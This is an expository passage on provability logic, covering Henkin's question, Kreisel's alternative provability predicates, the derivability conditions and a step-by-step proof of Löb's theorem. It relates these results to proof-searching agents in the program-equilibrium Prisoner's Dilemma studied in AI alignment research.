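# Henkin's question, Löb's theorem and Solovay's completeness theorem, and what proof-based agents in alignment theory take from them

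## Arithmetic, coded proofs and agents that read each other's code

Provability logic studies what a formal theory can prove about its own proofs. It grew out of a question that Leon Henkin posed in 1952. Kurt Gödel had shown in 1931 how to write a sentence of arithmetic that is equivalent to its own unprovability, and which is true but unprovable. Henkin asked about the opposite case, a sentence equivalent to its own provability. Martin Löb answered him in 1955 with a theorem about when a theory can prove "if φ is provable, then φ". In the 1970s, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic* recounts, researchers in several countries developed the theorem into a modal logic, a small system of rules for an operator □, read as "it is provable that". Robert Solovay proved in 1976 that the rules are complete, meaning that they yield everything arithmetic can prove, in these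 terms, about its own provability. Researchers in AI alignment later applied the same mathematics to programs that search for proofs about other programs, or about themselves, before they act.

### Proofs as numbers

Peano Arithmetic, or PA, is the standard first-order theory of the natural numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on. "First-order" means that its quantifiers range over numbers and never over sets of numbers. A handful of axioms fix how zero, "plus one", addition and multiplication behave: zero is not one more than any number, x + 0 = x, and the like. PA adds induction, which for every formula P with a free variable is the axiom

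(P(0) ∧ ∀x (P(x) → P(x+1))) → ∀x P(x).

PA has one induction axiom for each formula, so it has infinitely many axioms, but a program can check whether any given string is one of them. A proof in PA is a finite list of formulas in which every line is an axiom or follows from earlier lines by a rule of inference, and a short program can check such a list too. "PA ⊢ φ" means that there is a proof in PA whose last line is φ.

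Gödel's first step was to replace formulas and proofs with numbers. Give each symbol a number, say 1 for "0" and 2 for "=". The string "0 = 0" then becomes 2¹ · 3² · 5¹ = 90, and factoring 90 recovers the string. A proof is a list of strings, so it can be coded as a single number in the same way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems* explains that the choice of coding hardly matters, as long as expressions can be converted to numbers and back mechanically. The code of a formula φ is written ⌜φ⌝.

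With the coding in place, "p codes a correct proof of the formula with code x" is a relation between two numbers, and checking it is a finite computation. PA is strong enough to reproduce such computations. It has a formula Proof(p, x) such that, for any two particular numbers, PA proves the formula if the relation holds and proves its negation if it doesn't. One quantifier turns this into a formula for provability:

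□φ is the sentence ∃p Proof(p, ⌜φ⌝).

So □φ is an ordinary, if very long, sentence about adding and multiplying numbers, and it is true exactly when PA ⊢ φ.

Logicians use the name Σ1 for sentences of this shape, which claim that some search through the numbers succeeds. "This program eventually prints C" is another example. When a Σ1 sentence is true, PA proves it, because the steps of checking the number that the search finds can be written out as a proof. Hence if PA ⊢ φ, then PA ⊢ □φ. When a Σ1 sentence is false, the search runs forever, and no finite amount of checking proves that it will never succeed. PA can prove this by other means for some false Σ1 sentences, but not for all of them.

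### Truth, ⊢ and □

The truth of φ, the existence of a proof of φ, and the sentence □φ are different things, though they are easy to confuse. Let φ be 0 = 1, which logicians write as ⊥. ⊥ is false, and this is a fact about numbers. "PA ⊢ ⊥" is a claim about PA, made in ordinary mathematics rather than within PA. It is false if PA is consistent, that is, if PA never proves both a sentence and its negation. □⊥ is a sentence of arithmetic that is false under the same assumption, but it can appear as a line in a PA proof, while "PA ⊢ ⊥" cannot. Levine (2026) makes the same distinction in *Math for AI Safety*.

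The distinction starts to matter once negations come in:

- PA ⊬ ⊥: there is no proof of 0 = 1.
- PA ⊢ ¬⊥: there is a proof that 0 ≠ 1.
- PA ⊢ ¬□⊥: there is a proof that 0 = 1 has no proof.

The first holds if PA is consistent. The second holds unconditionally, directly from the axiom about zero. The third fails if PA is consistent, by a theorem of Gödel's described below. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, single out the same three for searches with a length limit, because a program's failure to find a proof of φ is not a proof of ¬φ.

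### The diagonal lemma

Self-reference enters through a general construction. The diagonal lemma states that for every formula A(x) with one free variable there is a sentence D such that

PA ⊢ D ↔ A(⌜D⌝).

Whatever property of code numbers A expresses, some sentence is provably equivalent to the claim that its own code has that property.

The proof, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems* gives in full, needs only substitution. Putting a number into a formula in place of its variable is a mechanical operation, so PA has a formula Sub(x, n, y) for "y codes the result of putting n into the formula with code x". Let B(x) be the formula

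∃y (Sub(x, x, y) ∧ A(y)),

which one can read as "putting x into the formula with code x gives something with property A". B(x) has a code of its own; call it k. Now let D be B(k). Unpacked, D reads "putting k into the formula with code k gives something with property A". But the formula with code k is B(x), and putting k into it gives B(k), which is D. PA can carry out this computation and prove that ⌜D⌝ is its only result, and the equivalence follows.

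Programmers know the trick from quines, programs that print their own source code without reading it from a file. A quine contains a template with a gap, plus an instruction to print the template with a quotation of the template in the gap. B(x) corresponds to the template, the number k to the quotation, and D to the filled-in text. Kleene's recursion theorem of 1938 generalizes the trick, letting a programmer write any program as if it already had its own source code. *Program Equilibrium in the Prisoner's Dilemma via Löb's Theorem* (LaVictoire, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2014) uses "quining" for both tools.

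The lemma makes D and A(⌜D⌝) provably equivalent, so they have the same truth value, but they need not be the same sentence or have the same meaning. An agent that takes an opponent's code as input corresponds to a formula with a free variable, so defining one that refers to itself requires a stronger lemma: for every ψ(z, x) there is a formula F(x) with PA ⊢ F(x) ↔ ψ(⌜F⌝, x). According to Smorynski's *Fifty Years of Self-Reference in Arithmetic* (1981), Gödel produced one instance of self-reference in 1931, Rosser stated the lemma for sentences in 1939, and Montague published the form with free variables only in 1962, 24 years after Kleene's theorem.

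### What PA cannot prove

Applying the lemma to "x is not provable" gives Gödel's sentence G, with PA ⊢ G ↔ ¬□G. If PA ⊢ G, then PA ⊢ □G, because PA proves □A whenever it proves A. But the equivalence also gives PA ⊢ ¬□G, so PA is inconsistent. Hence, if PA is consistent, it does not prove G, so ¬□G is true, and therefore G is too.

Could PA refute G instead? If PA ⊢ ¬G, then PA ⊢ □G, and PA has proved that a certain search succeeds when in fact it fails. Consistency alone does not rule this out. One has to assume that PA proves no false Σ1 sentence, a property called Σ1-soundness. With that assumption G is neither provable nor refutable. This is the core of Gödel's first incompleteness theorem, which in its general form applies to every consistent theory that contains a modest amount of arithmetic and whose axioms a machine can recognise. (Rosser showed in 1936, with a more elaborate sentence,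 that consistency is enough after all.)

The second incompleteness theorem comes from running the first half of this argument inside PA. The sentence ¬□⊥ expresses that PA is consistent. The reasoning from consistency to the unprovability of G is elementary enough to carry out in PA, so PA ⊢ ¬□⊥ → G. If PA proved ¬□⊥, it would therefore also prove G, which is impossible if PA is consistent. So if PA is consistent, it does not prove ¬□⊥. Smorynski notes that ¬□⊥ and G are equivalent in PA.

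A corollary that comes up constantly with agents is that PA, if consistent, proves no sentence of the form ¬□ψ, even when ψ is plainly false. A contradiction implies everything, so PA ⊢ □⊥ → □ψ for any sentence ψ, and by contraposition PA ⊢ ¬□ψ → ¬□⊥. If PA proved that some sentence was unprovable, it would therefore prove its own consistency, which Gödel's second incompleteness theorem rules out. Any argument fails at the step where it needs PA to prove that an unlimited search for PA proofs will find nothing.

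### Soundness and the tower above PA

A theory of arithmetic is sound if everything it proves is true of the natural numbers. Σ1-soundness requires this only for claims that some search succeeds, and consistency is weaker still. For example, PA with □⊥ added as an axiom is consistent, because PA does not prove ¬□⊥, but it proves the false claim that a search for a proof of 0 = 1 succeeds. An agent that trusted this theory could act on a proof that some program will halt with a certain output when the program in fact runs forever.

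PA itself is sound by the usual mathematical standard, since its axioms are true of the numbers and its rules preserve truth. That argument takes place outside PA. Inside, the closest thing is the principle of reflection, □φ → φ, taken one sentence φ at a time, and for φ = ⊥ reflection simply is the consistency statement that PA cannot prove. (Löb's theorem settles exactly which instances PA does prove.)

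A stronger theory can take as an axiom what PA lacks. Let PA+0 be PA, and let PA+(n+1) be PA+n together with the axiom that PA+n is consistent. LaVictoire and colleagues write that axiom as ¬□…□⊥, with n+1 boxes. It needs that many because □ always means provability in PA. PA+1 has the extra axiom ¬□⊥, so it is inconsistent exactly when PA proves □⊥. That condition is written □□⊥, and PA+2 adds its negation as an axiom. If PA is sound, each new axiom is true, so every PA+n is sound.

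### A Prisoner's Dilemma between programs

In the Prisoner's Dilemma two players each choose to cooperate (C) or defect (D), once, without seeing the other's choice. Typical payoffs, with the row player's first, are:

| | Other plays C | Other plays D |
|---|---|---|
| **Plays C** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **Plays D** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Each player scores one point more by defecting, whatever the other does, so both defect and get 1, though both would prefer the 2 they would get if both cooperated. Any payoffs ranked in the same order create the same problem.

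In this version of the game, each player submits a program that can read the other's source code before it moves. Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, write the game as one line of Python that runs each agent with the other's source as its input. Howard and McAfee found a cooperative program for this setting in the 1980s, and Tennenholtz rediscovered it in 2004. The program, now known as CliqueBot, cooperates if the opponent's source is identical to its own and defects otherwise. Two CliqueBots get 2 each, and a player who swaps in something else gets at most 1, so neither player has a reason to switch. But one extra space in either program's code makes both defect. A program can avoid this problem by running the opponent's code to see what it does, but two programs that simulate each other never finish.

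A program can search for a proof of what its opponent will do. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) represents each agent as a formula of arithmetic X with one free variable. X(Y) is the sentence formed by putting Y's code into X. X cooperates with Y if X(Y) is true and defects if it is false.

Even the simplest opponent, DefectBot, shows why the choice of theory matters. DefectBot defects against everyone, and PA ⊢ [DefectBot(X) = D] for any X. A PA proof that DefectBot cooperates would therefore give a contradiction in PA. This is itself provable in PA, so PA ⊢ □[DefectBot(X) = C] → □⊥. PA+1 has the axiom ¬□⊥, so it proves that no PA proof of DefectBot's cooperation exists. By the corollary above, PA does not prove this. An agent that relies on PA can therefore prove what DefectBot does, but it cannot prove how a second agent will act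 if that second agent defects only because it found no proof that DefectBot cooperates.

The formulas also idealise the agents, because a real program that searches through all proofs without finding one never stops, and so never reaches its instruction to defect. LaVictoire and colleagues avoid this problem by giving their agents an oracle, an imaginary device that reports whether a sentence is provable. They expect their results to carry over to searches with a suitable length limit. Critch and colleagues are less sure that existing results in logic are enough to show this for every such agent.

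Much of this work came from researchers around the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation in Berkeley, California. In 2013 and 2014 they used provability to study cooperation between programs and an agent's trust in its successors. The paper on cooperation by Barasz and colleagues grew out of a MIRI workshop in April 2013, according to its co-author LaVictoire. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* (2013) addressed trust in successors by modelling agents that approve the construction of agents very like themselves.

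In both strands, the agent's definition gives a checker an equivalence between what the agent does and some statement containing □. PA can prove this equivalence because it only restates the code, but the rest of the argument needs more. It may assume that whatever PA proves is true, which we can do from outside PA but PA cannot do in general. It may also need a proof that some statement is provable in PA, which PA can always give when the statement is provable, or a proof that the statement is unprovable in PA, which takes at least PA+1. Analysing any agent defined by proof search therefore means identifying which facts about provability the argument for its behaviour uses.

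## Choosing a formula for "provable": Henkin's question and Kreisel's reply

The sentence □φ uses the formula ∃p Proof(p, x) for provability. Other formulas are true of exactly the same sentences, and the answer to Henkin's question can depend on which formula we use.

Henkin published the question in the *Journal of Symbolic Logic* in June 1952, and *The Henkin Sentence* (Halbach and Visser, 2014) reprints it. He took any standard formal system Σ adequate for number theory, and a formula with code number q that "expresses the proposition" that the formula with code number q is provable in Σ. He asked whether this formula is provable in Σ or independent of it, meaning that Σ neither proves nor refutes it.

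Modern versions of Henkin's question are shorter. Grabmayr, Halbach and Ye (2023), for example, use "the Henkin sentence" for the sentence that asserts its own provability, and logicians usually work with any sentence h such that PA ⊢ h ↔ □h. Halbach and Visser point out that Henkin instead asked about a formula that *expresses* the provability of formula number q, where q is its own number. He did not mention self-reference. He also cannot have meant every sentence that satisfies the equivalence, because 0 = 0 satisfies it. PA proves both 0 = 0 and □(0 = 0), so it proves that they are equivalent. Henkin left open which formula of arithmetic expresses provability, and how to get from that formula to a sentence with the right code. Different choices give different sentences, and nobody in 1952 had much reason to expect the same answer for all of them.

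Henkin also didn't ask whether his formula is refutable. Halbach and Visser think he had probably ruled this out already. If PA refuted h, it would also prove ¬□h, but PA proves no sentence of that form unless PA is inconsistent.

### Why truth does not settle it

Gödel's sentence G is equivalent to ¬□G, so if G were false, PA would prove a false sentence, which a sound theory cannot do. G is therefore true and unprovable in PA.

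The same reasoning does not settle whether PA proves h when PA ⊢ h ↔ □h. If h is true, then □h is true and PA proves h. If h is false, then □h is false and PA does not prove h. Both cases are consistent with the soundness of PA, since a sound theory proves only true sentences.

| | If the sentence is true | If the sentence is false |
|---|---|---|
| **Gödel's G** | unprovable: possible | provable: impossible for a sound theory |
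| **Henkin's h** | provable: possible | unprovable: possible |

Blanck (2006), in *On Rosser sentences and proof predicates*, draws the same contrast between G, which is evidently true and unprovable, and h, whose truth and provability are both unclear at first sight. The English sentence "This sentence is true" has a similar problem, since it can consistently be called either true or false. Deciding between the two possibilities for h requires knowing more about how the provability formula behaves inside PA.

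### Kreisel's two formulas

The logician Georg Kreisel replied in 1953 that the answer depends on the formula. He first proposed a test for whether a formula P(x) expresses provability. Applied to PA, it requires that for every φ,

PA ⊢ P(⌜φ⌝) if and only if PA ⊢ φ.

Prov(x) abbreviates the ordinary formula ∃p Proof(p, x), so □φ is Prov(⌜φ⌝). Prov passes the test. If PA ⊢ φ, then □φ is a true Σ1 sentence and PA proves it. Conversely, if PA ⊢ □φ, then □φ is true because PA is Σ1-sound, so φ has a proof.

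Kreisel then gave two more formulas that pass, one whose Henkin sentence is provable and one whose Henkin sentence is refutable. The versions below are simpler ones that Henkin suggested and Kreisel mentioned in footnotes.

Both need a sentence that contains a term for its own code. The construction behind the diagonal lemma supplies one if PA has a symbol sub(n, m) for the code of the formula obtained by substituting the number m into the formula with code n. (Adding symbols for computable functions is only a convenience.) For any formula A(x), let k be the code of A(sub(x, x)) and let t be the term sub(k, k). Then PA ⊢ t = ⌜A(t)⌝.

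**A provable Henkin sentence.** Apply the construction to the formula "x = x ∨ Prov(x)". It gives a term t with

PA ⊢ t = ⌜t = t ∨ Prov(t)⌝.

Let Prov⁺(x) be the formula x = t ∨ Prov(x), or "x is this sentence, or x is provable", and let H⁺ be Prov⁺(t). Written out, H⁺ is t = t ∨ Prov(t), so t names the code of H⁺, as Henkin's description requires. PA proves H⁺ because the first disjunct, t = t, is a truth of logic.

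**A refutable Henkin sentence.** Apply the construction to "x ≠ x ∧ Prov(x)". It gives a term u with

PA ⊢ u = ⌜u ≠ u ∧ Prov(u)⌝.

Define Prov⁻(x) as x ≠ u ∧ Prov(x), or "x is provable, and x is not this sentence". Let H⁻ be Prov⁻(u), that is, u ≠ u ∧ Prov(u). PA refutes H⁻, again by logic alone.

Both formulas pass Kreisel's test. For any sentence other than H⁺, PA proves that its code differs from t, so Prov⁺ and Prov agree on it. PA proves both H⁺ and Prov⁺(⌜H⁺⌝), as the test requires. Likewise, Prov⁻ agrees with Prov on every sentence except possibly H⁻. PA refutes both H⁻ and Prov⁻(⌜H⁻⌝), so if PA is consistent it proves neither, which also satisfies the test.

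So both possibilities for h in the table occur. H⁺ is true and provable, and H⁻ is false and unprovable, even though the formulas that produce them hold of exactly the same sentences.

### Henkin's objection

In his 1954 review of Kreisel's paper, Henkin objected that Prov⁺ expresses "x is provable or x is equal to q", which is a different proposition from "x is provable" even though it holds of the same sentences. The ordinary formula expresses provability directly, and Kreisel's methods gave no indication of the answer for that formula. Henkin thought a proper account of what a formula expresses would need its own axioms. According to Halbach and Visser, no such account ever appeared.

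The objection is intuitively right about both formulas, but it only has mathematical consequences for Prov⁻. PA proves H⁺, so it also proves □H⁺, and the extra disjunct in Prov⁺ therefore adds nothing. PA can prove this equivalence, ∀x (Prov⁺(x) ↔ Prov(x)), so the two formulas are interchangeable in every argument. To prove that the extra conjunct in Prov⁻ removes nothing, PA would have to prove ¬□H⁻, and it cannot prove any sentence of that form. So PA cannot prove that Prov⁻ and Prov hold of the same sentences, although we can show this by reasoning outside PA.

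Halbach and Visser point out a further gap in Kreisel's reply, which Smorynski had noticed earlier. Kreisel built the term u first and tailored the formula Prov⁻ to fit it, instead of obtaining H⁻ by applying the usual diagonal construction to Prov⁻. The usual construction gives a different sentence, h′. Since h′ is not H⁻, Prov⁻ and Prov agree on it, so PA ⊢ h′ ↔ □h′, and h′ is provable by Löb's theorem. Prov⁻ therefore has both a refutable Henkin sentence and a provable one, and each contains a term for its own code.

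Kreisel's conclusion still holds with a better example. *Self-Reference in Arithmetic* (Halbach 2021) gives a formula, due to Visser, that passes Kreisel's test and for which the usual construction yields a refutable sentence. The usual construction is mechanical, so a formula can include a clause that excludes the sentence the construction will produce from it. A variant by Picollo yields a sentence that is neither provable nor refutable.

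*Self-Reference in Arithmetic I* (Halbach and Visser, 2014) describes how the status of a self-referential sentence can depend on the coding, on the formula for the property, and on how the sentence is constructed. The ordinary provability formula is unusually well behaved. Sentences that assert their own truth illustrate the dependence on the formula. PA can define truth for Σ1 sentences, and with the natural definition and a reasonable coding, the Σ1 sentence that asserts its own truth is refutable. But provability in a weaker theory, PA with induction only for Σ1 formulas, also defines Σ1 truth in PA, and Halbach notes that with this definition the corresponding sentence is provable.

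### The derivability conditions

Löb (1955), in *Solution of a Problem of Leon Henkin*, took up the case that Henkin said was still open. He did not try to define what it is for a formula to express provability. He listed conditions that the ordinary formula satisfies, and showed that they are enough to make every Henkin sentence provable. In their modern form there are three, and they must hold for all sentences φ and ψ:

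- **D1.** If PA ⊢ φ, then PA ⊢ □φ.
- **D2.** PA ⊢ □(φ → ψ) → (□φ → □ψ).
- **D3.** PA ⊢ □φ → □□φ.

Kurahashi (2019), in *A note on derivability conditions*, credits D1 and D2 to David Hilbert and Paul Bernays, and D3 to Löb. Hilbert and Bernays gave the first detailed proof of the second incompleteness theorem in 1939.

The ordinary formula satisfies D1 because PA proves every true Σ1 sentence. D1 is a rule about what PA proves and differs from the implication φ → □φ, which PA does not prove in general. For instance, if PA proved G → □G, it would refute G, because it also proves G → ¬□G. A Σ1-sound theory does not refute G.

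D2 holds because a proof of φ → ψ followed by a proof of φ becomes a proof of ψ when ψ is added as the last line. PA can prove that this always works.

D3 takes more effort. It amounts to carrying out the argument for D1 inside PA. Löb derives it as follows. The sentence □φ has the form ∃p f(p) = 0, where f is a computable function that takes the value 0 exactly when p codes a proof of φ. Hilbert and Bernays had shown that if f(p) = 0 then the corresponding equation, with the numeral for p filled in, is provable, and that the theory can prove this itself. From a proof of the equation for one particular p one gets a proof of ∃p f(p) = 0, and the theory can verify this step as well. Put together, the two steps give

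PA ⊢ ∃p f(p) = 0 → □(∃p f(p) = 0),

which is D3. The same reasoning shows that PA ⊢ σ → □σ for every Σ1 sentence σ.

D1 is one half of Kreisel's test, so any formula that passes the test satisfies D1, but it need not satisfy D2 or D3. Kurahashi proves in *The provability logic of all provability predicates* that D1 is the only modal principle, beyond ordinary propositional logic, that all provability predicates share.

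Löb's conditions also serve a different purpose from Kreisel's test. Kreisel answered that it depends on the formula chosen, so he needed every formula that passed his test to be a genuine provability formula, and many people doubted this. Since Löb's answer was "always provable", his conditions only had to admit every genuine one. They also admit the formula x = x, which satisfies D1, D2 and D3 but does not express provability, and this does no harm. Kreisel's test also rejects some formulas it should accept. Let Θ be PA with the false axiom □⊥. Θ is consistent, but it proves its own inconsistency and therefore proves, of every sentence, that Θ proves it. The natural formula for provability in Θ thus fails the test.

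### Where Prov⁻ goes wrong

Write □⁻φ for Prov⁻(⌜φ⌝). Halbach and Visser mention that Prov⁻ violates D2. To see why, assume that it satisfies D2 and follow what happens to ⊥ and H⁻:

1. PA ⊢ ⊥ → H⁻, because a contradiction implies everything.
2. PA ⊢ □⁻(⊥ → H⁻), by D1.
3. PA ⊢ □⁻⊥ → □⁻H⁻, by D2.
4. PA ⊢ ¬□⁻H⁻, because □⁻H⁻ is equivalent to u ≠ u ∧ Prov(u).
5. PA ⊢ ¬□⁻⊥, from lines 3 and 4.
6. PA ⊢ ¬□⊥, because ⊥ is not the sentence H⁻, and the two formulas agree on every other sentence.

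If PA is consistent, line 6 is impossible by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. Lines 1, 2 and 4 hold without D2, and together with line 3 they imply lines 5 and 6. So PA does not prove the implication in line 3, and D2 fails for ⊥ and H⁻.

□⁻ satisfies D3. Since □⁻φ is a Σ1 sentence, PA ⊢ □⁻φ → □(□⁻φ). We can replace the outer □ with □⁻ because □⁻φ, written with the numeral for φ's code, is never the sentence H⁻.

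This example also shows that a formula can fail the conditions even if PA does not prove its consistency statement. The consistency statement for Prov⁻, ¬□⁻⊥, is equivalent to ¬□⊥, so by the second incompleteness theorem PA does not prove it.

### Rosser's predicate

H⁻ is an artificial example, because the formula singles out one sentence for special treatment. J. Barkley Rosser's predicate, which goes back to his 1936 improvement of Gödel's theorem, treats all sentences alike:

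□ᴿφ is ∃p (Proof(p, ⌜φ⌝) ∧ ∀q ≤ p ¬Proof(q, ⌜¬φ⌝)).

Under □ᴿ, a proof of φ counts only if no proof of ¬φ has a smaller code. If PA is consistent, no provable sentence has a provable negation, so this condition never excludes a proof and □ᴿ passes Kreisel's test.

Yet PA proves ¬□ᴿ⊥. Let m be the code of a proof of ¬⊥. PA proves that if p codes a proof of ⊥ and no q ≤ p codes a proof of ¬⊥, then p < m. PA also proves, case by case, that none of the finitely many numbers below m codes a proof of ⊥, so it proves that there is no such p. The same argument shows, for any sentence φ, that if PA ⊢ ¬φ, then PA ⊢ ¬□ᴿφ.

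PA can prove ¬□ᴿ⊥ without proving its own consistency, ¬□⊥, which says that there is no proof of 0 = 1. ¬□ᴿ⊥ only rules out a proof of 0 = 1 that comes before every proof of 0 ≠ 1, and a finite check is enough to establish that.

The second incompleteness theorem holds for any formula that satisfies D1, D2 and D3. So, as Kurahashi (2019) observes in *Rosser provability and the second incompleteness theorem*, no Rosser predicate satisfies both D2 and D3. Whether D2, D3 or both fail depends on the order in which the formula Proof lists the proofs. Bernardi and Montagna, and independently Arai, found orderings for which D2 holds. Arai also found orderings for which D3 holds, and Guaspari and Solovay constructed Rosser predicates for which neither holds.

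A different list of plausible conditions may not help. Kurahashi constructs a Rosser predicate that satisfies all the conditions Hilbert and Bernays used in 1939, and PA still proves ¬□ᴿ⊥ for it. Their conditions do prevent PA from proving the stronger consistency statement they had in mind, that no formula is provable together with its negation. The two statements are equivalent for the ordinary provability formula, but not for some others. *Refinements of provability and consistency principles for the second incompleteness theorem* (2025) still lists open questions about which weaker sets of conditions rule out a proof of ¬P(⌜⊥⌝).

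A Henkin sentence of Rosser's predicate □ᴿ can be provable or refutable. If PA proves φ, it proves □ᴿφ, and if PA refutes φ, it refutes □ᴿφ. In both cases PA ⊢ φ ↔ □ᴿφ, so every sentence that PA proves or refutes, including 0 = 1, is a Henkin sentence of □ᴿ.

For the independent sentences, the answer again depends on the ordering of proofs. Kurahashi (2016), in *Henkin sentences and local reflection principles for Rosser provability*, characterised the sentences that can be Henkin sentences of some Rosser predicate. One example is the negation of Rosser's independent sentence ρ, which satisfies PA ⊢ ρ ↔ ¬□ᴿρ. If we replace the formula for "p is a proof of x" with a suitable new one that PA proves yields the same provable sentences, ¬ρ becomes a Henkin sentence of the new Rosser predicate. Since ¬ρ is independent of PA, some Rosser predicates have independent Henkin sentences.

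Kurahashi also constructed a Rosser predicate that has none. According to his talk *Rosser-type Henkin sentences and local reflection principles* (2014), PA proves □ᴿφ → φ for that predicate only when it proves or refutes φ. This resembles Löb's theorem, with the conclusion weakened from "proves" to "proves or refutes".

### Checking the formula in use

A much simpler change than Rosser's has a similar effect. Andrzej Mostowski's predicate, which Kurahashi also discusses, is

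□ᴹφ: ∃p (Proof(p, ⌜φ⌝) ∧ ¬Proof(p, ⌜⊥⌝)).

The formula □ᴹ excludes any proof whose conclusion is ⊥. PA proves ¬□ᴹ⊥ trivially, since nothing can both be a proof of ⊥ and not be one. For every sentence except ⊥, □ᴹ and □ agree. D3 holds, but D2 fails, because with D2 PA could prove from ¬□ᴹ⊥ that 0 = 0 and 0 = 0 → ⊥ are not both provable, and its own consistency would follow.

Solomon Feferman instead changed the formula that describes which sentences are axioms. His predicate satisfies D2 but is no longer Σ1, and it fails D3.

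All the formulas in this table hold of the same sentences, namely those that PA proves:

| Formula P | D2 | D3 | Does PA prove ¬P(⌜⊥⌝)? | Henkin sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prov | yes | yes | no | the provable sentences |
| Prov⁺ | yes | yes | no | the provable sentences |
| Prov⁻ | no | yes | no | the provable sentences and H⁻ |
| Mostowski's | no | yes | yes | the provable sentences and ⊥ |
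| Rosser's | never both D2 and D3 | never both D2 and D3 | yes | all provable and all refutable sentences, sometimes independent ones |
| Feferman's | yes | no | yes | the provable sentences and others, among them infinitely many of which no two are equivalent |

A programmer could easily write Mostowski's or Rosser's predicate by accident, by adding a seemingly harmless check that discards a proof ending in a contradiction, or one that drops a claim if the search has already found a proof of its negation. If PA is consistent, neither check changes the search's result for any sentence, so testing cannot reveal the difference. But PA's proofs about the search use the formula that describes it, and changing that formula can change what an agent like FairBot does against a copy of itself.

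Checking that a search accepts exactly the provable sentences therefore establishes only D1. D2 requires PA to prove that if φ → ψ and φ have accepted proofs, then ψ does too. D3 requires PA to prove that whenever the search succeeds, there is an accepted proof that it succeeds. In *Mechanizing Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems and Provability Logic*, Saitou and Noguchi (2026) keep these conditions separate in their computer-checked proofs, written in the Lean proof assistant. Their definition of a provability predicate includes only D1. D2 and D3 are separate assumptions, so anyone applying a theorem that uses them must first prove them for the formula at hand. Saitou and Noguchi do this for the standard predicate.

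## Proving Löb's theorem and tracking what each step uses

Löb presented his answer to Henkin at the International Congress of Mathematicians in Amsterdam in 1954 and published it in June 1955. The paper proves a general theorem, now named after him, and obtains the answer as a corollary:

**Löb's theorem.** If PA ⊢ □φ → φ, then PA ⊢ φ.

Löb's theorem applies to every sentence φ of arithmetic, not only to the self-referential sentence Henkin asked about, and it needs only the □φ → φ half of the equivalence φ ↔ □φ. It implies that PA proves the reflection instance □φ → φ only when PA proves φ. The converse holds by logic alone, since a provable sentence follows from any assumption. Gödel had already remarked in 1933 that a consistent system containing arithmetic cannot prove reflection for a contradiction. Löb's theorem extends this to every sentence that the system does not prove.

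In a footnote, Löb explains that an earlier version of the paper applied the method only to Henkin's problem, and that the referee suggested the general formulation. Halbach and Visser identify the referee as Henkin. Kreisel thought it must have been him when Visser asked, and Henkin later confirmed it.

The paper lists five conditions on the provability formula. The proof of the theorem uses three of them, D1, D2 and D3, and the other two serve only to derive D3.

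### The proof line by line

The proof uses a sentence ψ whose provability implies that φ is provable, and shows that PA proves this implication. Applying the diagonal lemma to the formula Prov(x) → φ gives a ψ that is provably equivalent to □ψ → φ. This ψ can be read as "if this sentence is provable, then φ".

Suppose PA proves ψ. Then it proves □ψ by D1. It also proves □ψ → φ, which is equivalent to ψ, so it proves φ. Lines 2 to 8 below formalize this argument inside PA, where the conclusion becomes □ψ → □φ.

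| Line | PA proves | Justification |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | ψ ↔ (□ψ → φ) | **diagonal lemma** |
| 2 | ψ → (□ψ → φ) | logic, from 1 |
| 3 | □(ψ → (□ψ → φ)) | **D1**, from 2 |
| 4 | □ψ → □(□ψ → φ) | **D2**, from 3 |
| 5 | □(□ψ → φ) → (□□ψ → □φ) | **D2** |
| 6 | □ψ → (□□ψ → □φ) | logic, from 4 and 5 |
| 7 | □ψ → □□ψ | **D3** |
| 8 | □ψ → □φ | logic, from 6 and 7 |
| 9 | □φ → φ | **hypothesis** |
| 10 | □ψ → φ | logic, from 8 and 9 |
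| 11 | ψ | logic, from 1 and 10 |
| 12 | □ψ | **D1**, from 11 |
| 13 | φ | logic, from 10 and 12 |

The proof uses both directions of line 1, left to right in line 2 and right to left in line 11. It never assumes that PA is sound, or even consistent. It is also constructive: given an actual PA proof of □φ → φ, a program can follow the table and write out a PA proof of φ. The new proof is longer than the old one, which matters once an agent's search has a length limit. (Payor's lemma, a variant with a different hypothesis that comes up with cooperating agents, needs neither D3 nor a self-referential sentence.)

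The hypothesis appears only in line 9. In *The Derivability Conditions, Again* (2012), Heck develops an observation of Visser's and points out that lines 1 to 8 therefore hold for every φ. If φ is ⊥, the same lines begin a proof of the second incompleteness theorem. Then ψ is equivalent to ¬□ψ, so it is a Gödel sentence, and line 8 reads □ψ → □⊥. By contraposition, PA ⊢ ¬□⊥ → ψ, which is the main step in that proof.

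The table also shows where the argument fails for the defective provability formulas. For Kreisel's Prov⁻ with φ = H⁻, PA proves the hypothesis in line 9 because it refutes □⁻H⁻, but line 5 fails. If PA proved line 5, line 8 would follow, and PA would prove ¬□⁻ψ. This formula is equivalent to ¬□ψ, which PA cannot prove if it is consistent.

Line 5 also fails for Mostowski's predicate, with φ = ⊥. Feferman's predicate satisfies D2, so line 7 fails instead. In each case PA proves the hypothesis in line 9 for a sentence that it does not prove, so someone who checked only that hypothesis would wrongly conclude that PA proves the sentence.

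### Applying it to Henkin's sentence

Let h be a sentence with PA ⊢ h ↔ □h. The right-to-left direction, □h → h, is the hypothesis of Löb's theorem for φ = h, so PA ⊢ h. This argument does not use the left-to-right direction, h → □h.

So every Henkin sentence of the ordinary provability formula is provable and, since PA is sound, true. Because they are all provable, they are also provably equivalent to one another and to 0 = 0. Soundness alone left open whether h was true and provable or false and unprovable. The proof establishes h without assuming that it is true, by constructing the sentence "if this sentence is provable, then h" and proving that sentence first.

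### A second proof, from Gödel's theorem

A different proof derives Löb's theorem by applying the second incompleteness theorem to T, the theory PA with the added axiom ¬φ. T proves χ exactly when PA proves ¬φ → χ, so we can write "T proves χ" in arithmetic as □(¬φ → χ), abbreviated □_T χ. The conditions D1, D2 and D3 for □_T follow from those for □.

1. PA ⊢ □φ → φ, by hypothesis.
2. PA ⊢ ¬φ → ¬□φ, by contraposition.
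3. T ⊢ ¬□φ, because ¬φ is an axiom of T.
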